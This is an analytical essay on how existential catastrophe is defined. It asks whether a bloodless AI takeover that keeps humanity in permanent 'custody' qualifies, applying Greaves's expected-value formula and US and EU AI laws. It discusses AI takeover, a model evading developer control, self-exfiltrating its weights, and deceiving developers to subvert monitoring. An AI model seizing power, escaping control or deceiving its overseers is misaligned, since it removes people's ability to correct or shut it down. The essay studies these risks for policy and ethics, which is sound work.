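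The foundation in the past concerns what earlier generations handed down. Extinction would destroy every language, tradition and body of poetry, and a collapse that ended civilization would destroy most of them. Most of this inheritance could continue under custody, as could the shared project that Adams describes. On this foundation, therefore, collapse is much closer to extinction than custody is.

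Virtue gives more support to Ord's grouping. He compares humanity to an adolescent gaining power faster than wisdom, and suggests that we can judge the character of humanity as a whole. A civilization that gambles its future on a dangerous technology is imprudent and impatient. It is equally imprudent whether the AI it builds kills people or keeps them in custody, and it would have been imprudent even if the gamble had succeeded. This criticism applies equally to custody and extinction, but only because it concerns how people acted, so it does not establish whether the outcomes are equally bad.

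Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, develops a version that does concern outcomes. He argues that a civilization can in principle have virtues that its members lack individually, much as an institution can be transparent or callous. To be an autonomous agent, a civilization must control its actions through reflection and its own choices. Sandberg names loss of autonomy as one of the main threats from AI. Humanity under permanent custody could no longer be prudent or patient about its future, because it would have no decisions to make about it. Its world might be peaceful, but Sandberg does not consider the kind of peace a totalitarian state can have a virtue.

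This is a good reason to think custody would be a grave loss even without counting people not yet born, but it has limits. Sandberg doubts that humanity is fully autonomous even now, because rival states cannot control what they do collectively, so custody would take away something humanity has only in part. He also points out that every other virtue depends on a civilization's continued existence. People under custody could still be honest with one another and kind to animals. In the passage Sandberg quotes, Ord allows that one might treat civilizational virtues merely as a way to diagnose weaknesses, in which case they give no separate reason to think custody a loss.

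Ord's last foundation is the possibility that we are alone in the universe. If we are the only beings who can respond to moral reasons, then we are the universe's only force for improvement. Extinction would remove that force completely. Under custody, people could still study the stars and tell right from wrong, but they could act on what they learned only within the limits the AI set. How close this loss comes to extinction depends on whether our cosmic significance lies in understanding the universe or in changing it. This foundation is weaker if there are moral agents elsewhere, or if the AI is one.

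Ord is right, then, that people can worry about extinction without sharing a theory of value, but whether they should worry as much about comfortable custody depends on which theory they hold. Cremer and Kemp make a related objection. They accept that civilizational virtue and obligations between generations explain why extinction should be a concern under many moral theories, but they deny that these reasons support strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the far future.

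### A contested ideal in a neutral definition

Cremer and Kemp think the problem begins with the definition. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. In their account, this approach combines longtermism, total utilitarianism and transhumanism, the view that exploring enhanced or posthuman ways of living has value. They write that in Bostrom's definition, Ord's, and the expected-value definition Ord proposed with Cotton-Barratt, the "tragedy to be averted is not the suffering or loss of existing humans" but the loss of future value.

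That fairly describes Ord's definition, but not his reasons for caring, which include the deaths of people alive now. Elsewhere they overstate their case by saying that Bostrom's typology counts anything short of the full use of available matter as a failure. Bostrom reserves the term "flawed realization" for futures that achieve only a small part of what was possible.

Cremer and Kemp object mainly to Ord's attempt to stay neutral about which futures are best. He treats humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it. He argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", where existential risk is very low, and then spend a long time deciding what to do with its future, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that we need to know what our potential is before we can identify threats to it, so we could not tell whether we had reached existential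 security without already having answered the question the Long Reflection is meant to settle.

They concede that this matters little for extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. It does matter for custody, in which the AI would leave people free to make art and raise children but stop them from governing themselves or settling other planets. To decide whether it had destroyed humanity's potential, we would have to say which of these options are worth most. Ord could reply that we should keep every option open until we have thought about it, but Cremer and Kemp answer that protecting some futures means giving up others, and that nobody wants to keep the option of a dystopia.

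They are less convincing about collapse. They object that Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe but never explains why farming or cities should bring humanity closer to its potential. Ord does explain, in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, that a collapse counts as an existential catastrophe if the survivors are more likely to die out than to rebuild. He doesn't imagine them living as foragers forever. Such a collapse is a slow extinction, which people can oppose without particularly valuing industry. This explanation doesn't extend to custody, because a careful custodian might keep people alive for as long as the Earth lasts.

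Readers raised other objections beneath Cremer's forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One found a future without industry abhorrent because nearly half of all children would die. Someone else replied that such a future is acceptable under some moral codes and not others, which was the paper's point. Another reader thought the paper often asserted its case against the techno-utopian approach with a citation or two instead of arguing for it. This criticism has some merit. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists to show that the approach is unrepresentative, but a person can reject consequentialism and still regard permanent rule by an AI as a catastrophe.

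Cremer and Kemp also complain that no definition specifies how much potential must be lost, or how sure we must be that the loss is permanent. One forum writer who has tried to make Ord's definition more precise interprets it as requiring the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and thinks the exact fraction is unimportant. For custody, the fraction matters less than how the loss is measured, because the impersonal and person-affecting views measure it so differently that they would disagree even if Ord had written "90%".

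They propose to solve this by dividing the field into four. *Extinction ethics* would cover how bad human extinction is, and *existential ethics* would cover which forms of society are good, now and in the far future. The studies of *catastrophic risks* and *extinction risks* would cover the causes and likelihood of such events. Scientists would then not need to agree on an ideal future before estimating the chance that AI kills everyone.

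This would have prevented the confusion over Ord's one in ten. But it would leave custody without a forecast. Custody is not extinction, and if nobody dies it is not a global catastrophe on the usual definitions, which require something like the loss of a tenth of the world's population. It would go to existential ethics, which evaluates societies but does not forecast them. Someone still needs to estimate how likely custody is. A forecaster can give it a separate probability without judging whether it is good or bad, as the analyst in the earlier example did.

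### Torres on good and bad extinctions

The philosopher Émile Torres had criticised the definition earlier, in the IEET essay. If humans evolved over millions of years into a wiser, kinder and more intelligent species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, yet nothing bad need have happened. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction, and it counts against anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the end of our species. Ord avoids this problem because his definition includes our successors.

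The Problem of Bad Extinction is harder for Ord. Torres imagines that researchers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent, kill every human, settle the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished, so under Bostrom's 2002 wording no existential catastrophe has occurred. Bostrom put "desirable" into the main definition in 2013, which lets him object to the killers' future. Ord could say that fanatics do not respond to moral reasons and so do not belong to humanity. But if they later became reasonable and used the stars well, he would struggle to say that humanity's potential had been destroyed.

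For people alive now, this is as bad as any other extinction. Torres's case is the reverse of comfortable custody, in which everyone lives but the outcome may still count as a catastrophe under the definition. Cremer and Kemp's division handles the case better because the end of *Homo sapiens* would count as an extinction whether evolution or murder caused it, and extinction ethics would explain the difference between the two.

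Torres also finds the word "permanent" too strong, because if humanity were crippled for a billion years and then recovered, no existential catastrophe would have taken place. Ord's "unrecoverable" has the same effect. Only permanent custody would count as an existential catastrophe, even though someone born today would notice no difference if the custody ended in a thousand years.

The IEET essay tentatively defines an existential risk by its effects on the present population "or any future population that we care about". This settles the two extinction cases, since we would welcome the wiser species but not the murderers. It makes our values an explicit part of the definition, whereas Cremer and Kemp want to keep values out of the study of extinction.

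In a later paper, Torres argued against the category itself, partly because it could lead people to justify atrocities. Torres quotes an example from the mathematician Olle Häggström, in which the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, as Bostrom estimates, removing that chance saves ten billion lives in expectation. A president who took this calculation literally might destroy Germany, killing more than 80 million people. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, removing the same chance saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and destroying Germany to do it would plainly be wrong.

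Häggström notes that such an attack might raise the risk of nuclear war by more than one in a million, and he concludes that some acts are wrong however much future value is at stake. A forum reader pointed out that governments have defended bombing civilians without appealing to astronomical numbers. Another thought that Torres had refuted at most Bostrom's conception of existential risk, not the broader idea. The example is a stronger objection to the valuation than to the category, since a person can classify the lunatic's weapon as an existential risk and still refuse to weigh the attack against future value.

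Torres also objects to how the definition treats futures that seem perfectly good. Suppose medicine improves for another decade, life expectancy reaches 95, the population settles at about eight billion, and then technology never advances again. People live like this for a billion years, with more chances to fulfil themselves than anyone has ever had. Under Bostrom's classification, this is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. One forum reader agreed with Torres that it was not a catastrophe, provided people could still leave the Earth one day, because otherwise they would inevitably go extinct.

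The example has the same population and duration as the comfortable custody described earlier, so it contains the same 8 × 10¹⁸ life-years. It also forgoes the same lives in space if people never leave Earth. But nobody rules over the people in it. Anyone who accepts this future but considers custody a catastrophe must therefore be objecting to the loss of power, not to the number of people who never get to live.

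## Greaves's formula calculated with both kinds of value

Greaves comes closest to supplying the threshold that Cremer and Kemp find missing from definitions of existential catastrophe. Her 2023 working paper, published in *The Monist* in 2024, replaces "potential" with expected value and gives a formula with an adjustable threshold. Researchers still use the older wording. For example, *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) defines existential risks almost exactly as Bostrom did. With Greaves's formula, anyone who chooses a valuation and some probabilities can calculate whether AI custody qualifies as an existential catastrophe.

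### Why expected value replaced potential

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed using expected value in 2015, after testing the older definitions on two imaginary regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, and rules for thousands of years until ash from a supervolcano stops all farming and everyone dies. If an existential catastrophe is extinction, it happened when the volcano erupted, although the regime had done most of the damage long before. Bostrom's definition handles this case well, because humanity's potential was gone once the regime took over.

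The second regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If it doesn't count, the definition leaves out an event that we should try to prevent for the same reasons as any other existential catastrophe. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the "permanent" loss was temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential "isn't binary". They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

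Custody could resemble the second regime. Suppose a good future is worth 100, permanent custody is worth almost nothing, and people think there is a 5% chance that the AI will one day give up power. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to about 5. If the AI then makes its rule irreversible, expected value falls from about 5 to almost nothing, which on this definition is a second existential catastrophe. If it gives up power instead, expected value rises from about 5 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this kind of gain an existential eucatastrophe.

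Greaves reaches a similar definition by asking what "potential" could mean. Defining it as the value of the best future that is still possible has two problems. Arguably, nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom by atom. And a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would make the best possible future very unlikely without reducing its value.

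Potential might instead mean the value we could expect if humanity always followed the best available course. Greaves rejects this too, since a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because people will not follow that course. She thinks the best reading of potential is plain expected value. On that reading, definitions based on potential and on expected value are theoretically equivalent, and she thinks it less confusing to drop the word "potential".

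Greaves also considers a definition based on how things actually turn out. With this definition, people living under a new AI ruler could not be sure that a catastrophe had happened until they knew whether its rule would last. Trivial acts could also count as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across the road would be one if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds that a little strange, though not clearly wrong.

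### The formula and its benchmark

Greaves's test compares an event with immediate, painless extinction. An event C qualifies if it would destroy more than a fraction α of the expected value that such an extinction would destroy. In slightly simplified notation, let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C its expected value if C happens, and E_X its expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

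E − E_C > α × (E − E_X).

She suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but she thinks this suits a concept that is itself vague. When extinction is bad, we can divide both sides by (E − E_X) and get the share of value lost:

share lost = (E − E_C) / (E − E_X).

The event qualifies if this share is greater than α.

E_C can be calculated by conditioning, which means treating C as news, or by imaging, which means working out what would follow if something brought C about. Greaves prefers imaging because discovering that a dictatorship is permanent is terrible news but does not cause the catastrophe. Her final definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, it would include the case of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them and dies, after which life returns to normal.

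Greaves warns that definitions that use extinction as the benchmark pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. For simplicity, she assumes that it is. Some people disagree, because they give suffering much more weight than happiness or because of what humans do to other animals. If extinction were only slightly bad, slightly bad events would count as existential catastrophes. If it were good, (E − E_X) would be negative, so even an event that changed nothing would satisfy the inequality and count as an existential catastrophe.

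Greaves expects people with such views to still want a concept that covers, for example, a totalitarian takeover. She leaves open what benchmark they should use, since it probably depends on why they think extinction is not so bad. If the reason is harm to animals, for instance, they could base the benchmark on the value of human lives alone.

Someone who counts only people alive now does think extinction is bad, so the inequality works as intended for them. But their benchmark is only 320 billion life-years, compared with at least 10³⁴ on the total view with space settlement. An event that left the distant future untouched could therefore destroy most of the value they count. Greaves does not apply her formula to this valuation, so the results below illustrate the formula and are not her own conclusions.

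### Custody on the total view

The table applies the formula to custody under five sets of assumptions. For now, it compares custody with a future in which nothing else goes wrong. Where a year under the AI is assumed to be worth less than a free year, the table values it at 80% of a free year.

| Whose lives count, and the assumptions | Life-years without custody | Life-years under custody, adjusted for quality | Share lost |
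|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone; free people would settle space | at least 10³⁴ | 80% of 8 × 10¹⁸ | nearly 100% |
| Everyone; people stay on Earth either way | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 80% of 8 × 10¹⁸ | 20% |
| People alive now; ordinary lifespans | 320 billion | 80% of 320 billion | 20% |
| People alive now; aligned AI would have given them 1,400 years each | 11.2 trillion | 320 billion | 97% |
| The same, but the custodian also cures ageing | 11.2 trillion | 11.2 trillion | none |

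With space settlement, custody passes at any threshold anyone is likely to choose. But the 10³⁴ is Bostrom's lower bound on what is possible, and the formula needs an expected value. Newberry (2021) tries to estimate one in *How many lives does the future hold?* The Sun gives out about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so he estimates that the Solar System could support around 20 quintillion people. If such a civilization lasted 2.5 billion years, his average of a wide range, it would contain about 10²⁷ lives.

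Even a one-in-a-million chance of settling the Solar System would add 10²¹ lives to the expected future. A custodian that kept eight billion people on Earth for a billion years would provide 8 × 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, so custody would destroy more than 99.99% of expected value. The share lost would fall below 50% only if the chance of settling the Solar System were less than about one in 12 billion. This assumes that free people who never left Earth would live as long and as well there as people in custody. It would be hard to justify that much confidence about anything humanity might do over millions of years.

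If people were going to stay on Earth anyway, custody destroys 20% of the value on the total view, the same share as for people alive now. The shares are equal because custody reduces the quality of every life by the same proportion, so the number of lives doesn't affect the result.

An Earth-bound humanity might even be better off in custody. Newberry estimates that people who never left the Earth could expect to survive for about a million years, given natural risks, which at 11 billion lives a century means at least 100 trillion future lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Greaves and MacAskill gets the same total from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth remains habitable, with ten billion lives a century. A custodian that guaranteed survival for the whole billion years would multiply that total by about 800. On the total view, its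 takeover would then be an existential eucatastrophe. Both estimates are meant to be conservative, so the real gain could be much smaller, but a custodian does not have to improve humanity's chances by much to make up for a 20% loss of quality.

The result with space settlement also assumes that the AI does nothing valuable with the rest of the universe. Greaves allows that the beings an AI creates could make up for human extinction. If the custodian kept humans on Earth but filled the galaxy with happy digital minds whose lives had 60% of the value of human settlement, the share lost would be 40%. Custody would then fail the test at both of her thresholds. The digital minds don't change the result for people alive now, because none of those minds exists yet.

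### Custody for people alive now

With ordinary lifespans, custody at 80% quality is not an existential catastrophe on the person-affecting valuation. This means only that it is much less bad than extinction. It is still an enormous harm, with a loss of 64 billion life-years, as many as would be lost if 1.6 billion people with an average of 40 years left died today.

Powerlessness alone would push the share lost above 50% only if a year under the AI were worth less than half as much as the year people would otherwise have had. At the 90% threshold, it would have to be worth less than a tenth. The comparison is with the life people would have had, which could be much better than life today. If an aligned AI would have doubled everyone's quality of life and the custodian provides only 80% of today's quality, people get 40% of what they could have expected and lose 60%.

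Longer lives matter more. Bostrom (2026) supposes that medicine developed by superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving people about 1,400 more years on average. If people would certainly have had those years and the custodian lets them have only the usual 40, they lose 97% of them, and custody is an existential catastrophe at both thresholds.

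But nobody can be certain of a cure for ageing. Let p be the probability that people alive now would have received the long life if there had been no takeover, and suppose that otherwise they would have lived 40 more years. Each person's expected remaining life without custody is

1,400p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 1,360p years.

Under custody it is 40 years, so

share lost = 1,360p / (40 + 1,360p).

The share lost is greater than 50% when 1,360p is greater than 40 (p above about 3%), and greater than 90% when 1,360p is greater than 360 (p above about 26%). Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of the long life would therefore count custody as an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold, since the share lost is 77%, but not at the higher one. For many reasonable estimates of p, the choice between 50% and 90% determines whether custody counts, whereas it hardly matters on the total view with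 space settlement.

A remark in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", quoted in the blog post *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), bears on the size of p. Given the poor record of technological forecasting, Bostrom thought it unwarranted to say there was less than, say, a 1% chance that some people alive today will live to benefit from space settlement. With 1,400-year lives, p = 1% gives a loss of only 25%. But Bostrom was thinking of people who might live for billions of subjective years. If the long life lasted a billion years, a one-in-25-million chance would be enough to pass the 50% threshold.

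The post also considers whether people could divide. If a machine scanned someone's brain and ran two copies of her mind, some philosophers would say that both copies are people who existed before the scan and shared one body until then. On this view, the eight billion people alive now could become any number of people without anyone new coming into existence. A custodian that prevented this would deprive them of almost as much value as humanity loses on the total view. Other philosophers hold that dividing a person ends her life, in which case the possibility changes little.

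These results treat every extra year as equally valuable, and discounting weakens them. The middle discount rate in Bostrom's models is 3%, meaning that people value each year 3% less than the one before. At that rate, and with the same risk of dying every year, the loss falls from 97% to 44% even if people are certain to lose the long life, so custody is no longer an existential catastrophe at either threshold. At a rate of 1.5%, the loss is 61%, so custody is again an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. Diminishing returns, where extra years gradually matter less because people already have so many, have less effect. At the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, the loss is still about 93%.

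The custodial AI could also cure ageing. People would then live the same 1,400 years as under an aligned AI, and only their lower quality of life would count as a loss. If life in custody were as good as life outside it, 700 years each would limit the loss to 50%, and 140 years would limit it to 90%. The case for calling custody a catastrophe is therefore strongest if the AI feeds and houses people but does not extend their lives, whether through indifference or for some other reason.

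### How the forecast changes the classification

The formula uses the expected value of the future as things stand, which includes the chance that everyone dies anyway. The comparisons so far have assumed that people survive without custody. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that AI soon kills everyone and a 90% chance that people live out their ordinary 40 years in freedom. They can expect 36 years each. Custody at 80% quality is worth 32 years, so they lose 11%, rather than the 20% they would lose if survival were certain. If the chance of extinction is 20%, they lose nothing, and if it is higher, custody improves their prospects.

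The long life makes people less willing to accept custody, but extreme pessimism still has an effect. Someone who thinks extinction is 95% likely, and that she will otherwise live 1,400 years, can expect 70 years on average. Forty years in custody is 43% less than that, so for her custody is not an existential catastrophe. If she thought extinction was 98% likely, she would be better off in custody. On the total view with space settlement, a 2% chance of the good future is worth vastly more than certain custody, so no ordinary amount of pessimism changes the result.

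This complicates the earlier distinction between classification and probability. Under Bostrom's definition, an analyst can usually decide whether custody counts as an existential catastrophe before estimating how likely it is, but under Greaves's, the analyst needs a forecast before classifying it. Two analysts could agree about what custody would be like and whose lives matter, yet disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe because one is more optimistic about the alternative. Greaves's approach makes sense for choosing between actions, because how bad an event is depends on what it replaces, but it makes different people's estimates of existential risk harder to compare.

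Optimism also affects whether we describe the same possibility as a loss or a gain. If p is 1%, custody at full quality fails the test, but a cure for ageing would raise people's expected remaining lifespan from about 54 years to 1,400, which makes it a eucatastrophe. If p is 99%, the cure would add almost nothing to the lifespan people already expect, while custody would take away nearly all of it. Greaves makes the general point that when a good outcome is already unlikely, missing it is close to the status quo.

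The date of the judgement also matters. Once everyone knows that an AI has taken over, they already expect it to rule, so the formula gives no further loss. Greaves suggests we can still say the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe, judged by the evidence people had before it happened. On the person-affecting valuation, the date also determines whose lives we count. A judgement made just before the takeover covers the people who lose the future they expected, but not grandchildren born in custody, who never had any other prospects.

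### Events that join or leave the class

Counting only people alive now also changes how the formula classifies events unrelated to custody. Suppose a pandemic kills 90% of the world's population, and the survivors eventually rebuild everything. If the victims are a cross-section of humanity, people alive now lose 288 billion of their 320 billion life-years, or 90%. That is well above the 50% threshold and exactly at the 90% one. The formula requires a loss of more than 90%, but the survivors' suffering in the aftermath would surely push the total above that.

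On the total view, the same pandemic falls far short of either threshold. If recovery took a thousand years and humanity then lived on Earth for the rest of a billion years, less than a millionth of the total value would be lost. Bostrom writes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse of civilization, so anyone who thinks a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why. If recovery is uncertain, the share lost is roughly the probability that it never happens. A totalist who uses the 50% threshold would therefore count the pandemic as an existential catastrophe only if she thought the survivors were more likely than not to never recover.

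The pandemic meets Greaves's requirement of a permanent loss even though humanity recovers. This valuation counts the lives of the people who died, and their loss is as permanent as it would have been if nobody had survived.

Other events stop qualifying as existential catastrophes when we count only people alive now. One of Greaves's examples is extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't make humanity die out any sooner. If the population fell because people had fewer children, nobody alive now would lose any years of life. On the total view, with humanity confined to Earth, the event would qualify at the 50% threshold if it permanently cut the population by more than half. If people could still settle space, it probably wouldn't qualify, because most future lives would be elsewhere.

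On the person-affecting valuation, even some human extinctions would not be existential catastrophes. Suppose everyone now alive became infertile, and machines looked after the last generation as it grew old. Humanity would be extinct in little more than a century, and on the total view almost all of its value would be lost. People alive now might be miserable about having no children or successors, but unless this reduced the quality of their lives by more than half, they would keep most of what the person-affecting valuation counts.

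## Laws that define AI catastrophe by deaths and damage

Classifying an event with Greaves's formula requires a valuation and a forecast. Legislators writing duties for AI companies have wanted a definition that is easier to apply, and two American states have chosen one based on the number of casualties and the amount of damage. The table covers those states' laws, an older federal Act and a European code of practice, none of which mentions lost potential. It shows whether an AI takeover that killed no one would meet each definition.

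| Text and term | What it covers | Would a takeover that killed no one count? |
|---|---|---|
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act: "existential risk" | Human extinction | No |
| The same Act: "global catastrophic risk" | Serious harm or setback to civilization worldwide | Probably |
| California's SB 53: "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property losses, in one incident | Only if it injured enough people or cost enough property |
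| New York's RAISE Act: "catastrophic risk" | The same | The same |
| EU Code of Practice: "loss of control" | People unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes |

### Extinction and setbacks in federal law

In 2022, Congress defined existential risk in Title 6 of the U.S. Code as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition excludes a future in which AI keeps humans alive under its control, even if that control never ends. It also excludes a permanent collapse of civilization that leaves a few thousand survivors.

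Global catastrophic risk, the wider category, covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths. An AI takeover that ended self-government everywhere would seem to qualify. But if the AI kept cities running and cured diseases, someone might deny that it had set civilization back. The answer depends on whether we compare civilization under the AI with civilization before the takeover or with what it would otherwise have become. The second comparison involves lost potential, so it raises the disputes about how to measure it.

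For emergency planning, the Act also defines a "catastrophic incident" as a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or disruption that severely affects, among other things, "government functions in an area". A takeover could meet that last condition without hurting anyone, if it counts as a disaster.

The Act is in force, but it places no duties on AI developers. The Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report every ten years that includes expert estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating this work. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the first assessment for the research organization RAND.

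### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 places duties on anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

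The full text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in two parts. The first part, on harm, requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to "more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss.

The second part is how the harm comes about. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

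- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Evading control is therefore a catastrophe only if it leads to the deaths, injuries or losses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly lists evading control as an alternative to the deaths and damage, which would make any risk of a model escaping control a catastrophic risk.

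Under California's SB 53, an AI takeover that ended human self-government without killing anyone could still qualify as a catastrophe because of the property losses. The law counts both tangible and intangible property. An AI could hardly rule the world without controlling power stations, data centres and weapons, and if it seized them, their owners would lose far more than a billion dollars.

The definition would not cover a takeover in which the AI gained power by persuasion, or in which companies and governments gradually delegated decisions until they could no longer take them back. Either could happen without any loss of property or a single identifiable incident. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If a president lawfully gave an AI control of the armed forces and it later refused to give that control back, a developer might argue that the exclusion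 applied.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. If no one is harmed, a developer must still report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion therefore apply here too, because they define catastrophic risk.

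New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definition in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's, with thresholds of "more than fifty people" and "more than one billion dollars".

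New York's text also excludes falls in share value from property damage and loss. If an AI takeover crashed the stock market but left every building and machine with its owner, the lost share value would not count toward the billion dollars.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. On November 10, 2026, New York opened a portal for developers to register, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. State lawmakers have also proposed but not enacted a "RAISE Act 2.0" with fines for each day of a violation, which PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes.

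California's threshold also changed during drafting. A State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 puts it at more than 100 people. No theory of value explains why a catastrophe should start at 51 deaths or at 101, and the choice is at least as arbitrary as Greaves's choice between 50% and 90%.

### Loss of control without victims

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has "a significant impact on the Union market" and can spread at scale. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or damage, and the impact can come from a model's reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a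 whole.

The Code names four systemic risks that providers must always assess: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Custody fits this description even if everyone is healthy and nobody has lost any property. It would also have the wider effects that Article 3(65) requires, since a ruler nobody can remove affects fundamental rights and society as a whole.

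Even if "risks from" losing control means only the further harms that follow, those harms need not include casualties. The Code also lists irreversibility and difficulty of reversal among the features that contribute to a systemic risk. Bostrom and Ord require permanence, but the Code treats it as an aggravating feature, so a provider would have to consider temporary custody as well.

If a model copied itself out of its developer's servers and hurt no one, the Code and the California law would treat the incident differently. A company that has signed the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning that its model was involved. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power could use them to run it. The company has ten days to report a death. In California, a company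 must report exfiltration only if it results in death or bodily injury or qualifies on some other ground, such as deception.

The AI Act is binding, but the Code is voluntary, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Act's obligations have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

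### Whose deaths a threshold counts

A legal casualty threshold counts different people from a person-affecting view, though the two can look alike because both ignore the vast number of people who might have lived if a catastrophe had not happened.

Suppose an AI system kills 51 people in 2060, all of them born after 2040. If SB 53 is still in force, this is as much a catastrophe as 51 deaths this year, because the law's definition places no limit on when victims were born. The only people a casualty threshold excludes entirely are those who never exist. By contrast, a view that counts only people alive now would give these 51 deaths no weight. A developer can't foresee much about 2060, but that is a limit on forecasting, not on whose lives count.

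If an AI helped someone release a virus that caused universal infertility, the example from the previous section, a court might well decide that billions of living people had suffered a serious injury. The event would then easily pass the threshold, but the generations who were never born would not add to the count.

A casualty threshold also leaves out benefits that people fail to receive. On the person-affecting valuation, custody can be an existential catastrophe just because the custodian withholds a cure for ageing that people would otherwise have had. But if those people then died of old age, it would be hard to argue that the custodian had contributed to their deaths in the sense SB 53 intends.

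The threshold in California's SB 53 only determines which risks developers must assess and disclose. It does not rank outcomes from better to worse, as an axiology must. It covers the deaths of 51 people aged 90 but not the deaths of 50 infants. Legislators did not have to believe that the first outcome was worse to vote for the bill, and a totalist could vote for it without contradicting herself.

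### Measurability and its price

The main advantage of a casualty definition is that people can apply it. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has reason to believe one has occurred. A large developer that fails to report in time faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. A compliance officer can find out within 72 hours whether anyone has died, but not what fraction of humanity's expected value has been lost, and no court could fairly fine her company for getting that fraction wrong.

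People who disagree about the ideal future can also use the same definition, which is much of what Cremer and Kemp hoped to achieve by separating the study of catastrophes from the study of good societies. Loss of control is harder to define, because the term covers both a model that ignores a shutdown command for an afternoon and one that rules the world permanently. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says policymakers have to act without "an actionable, shared understanding" of the term, although it appears in both SB 53 and the EU Code.

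A precise threshold is less useful before an incident than after one, when people can count the deaths. A developer assessing catastrophic risk still has to forecast whether its model might kill more than 50 people, and the threshold doesn't make that forecast any easier.

A law that defines catastrophe by deaths and damage may miss a permanent loss of control. How much this matters depends on how often takeovers would be bloodless. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1% chance of taking over the world, and that half of all takeovers would kill large numbers of people. That leaves a 0.5% chance of mass death, which the developer would surely have to treat as material. Most of what it could do to reduce that risk, such as monitoring the model more closely or delaying its release, would also make bloodless takeovers less likely, so the law may still do much to prevent them even though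 it doesn't cover them.

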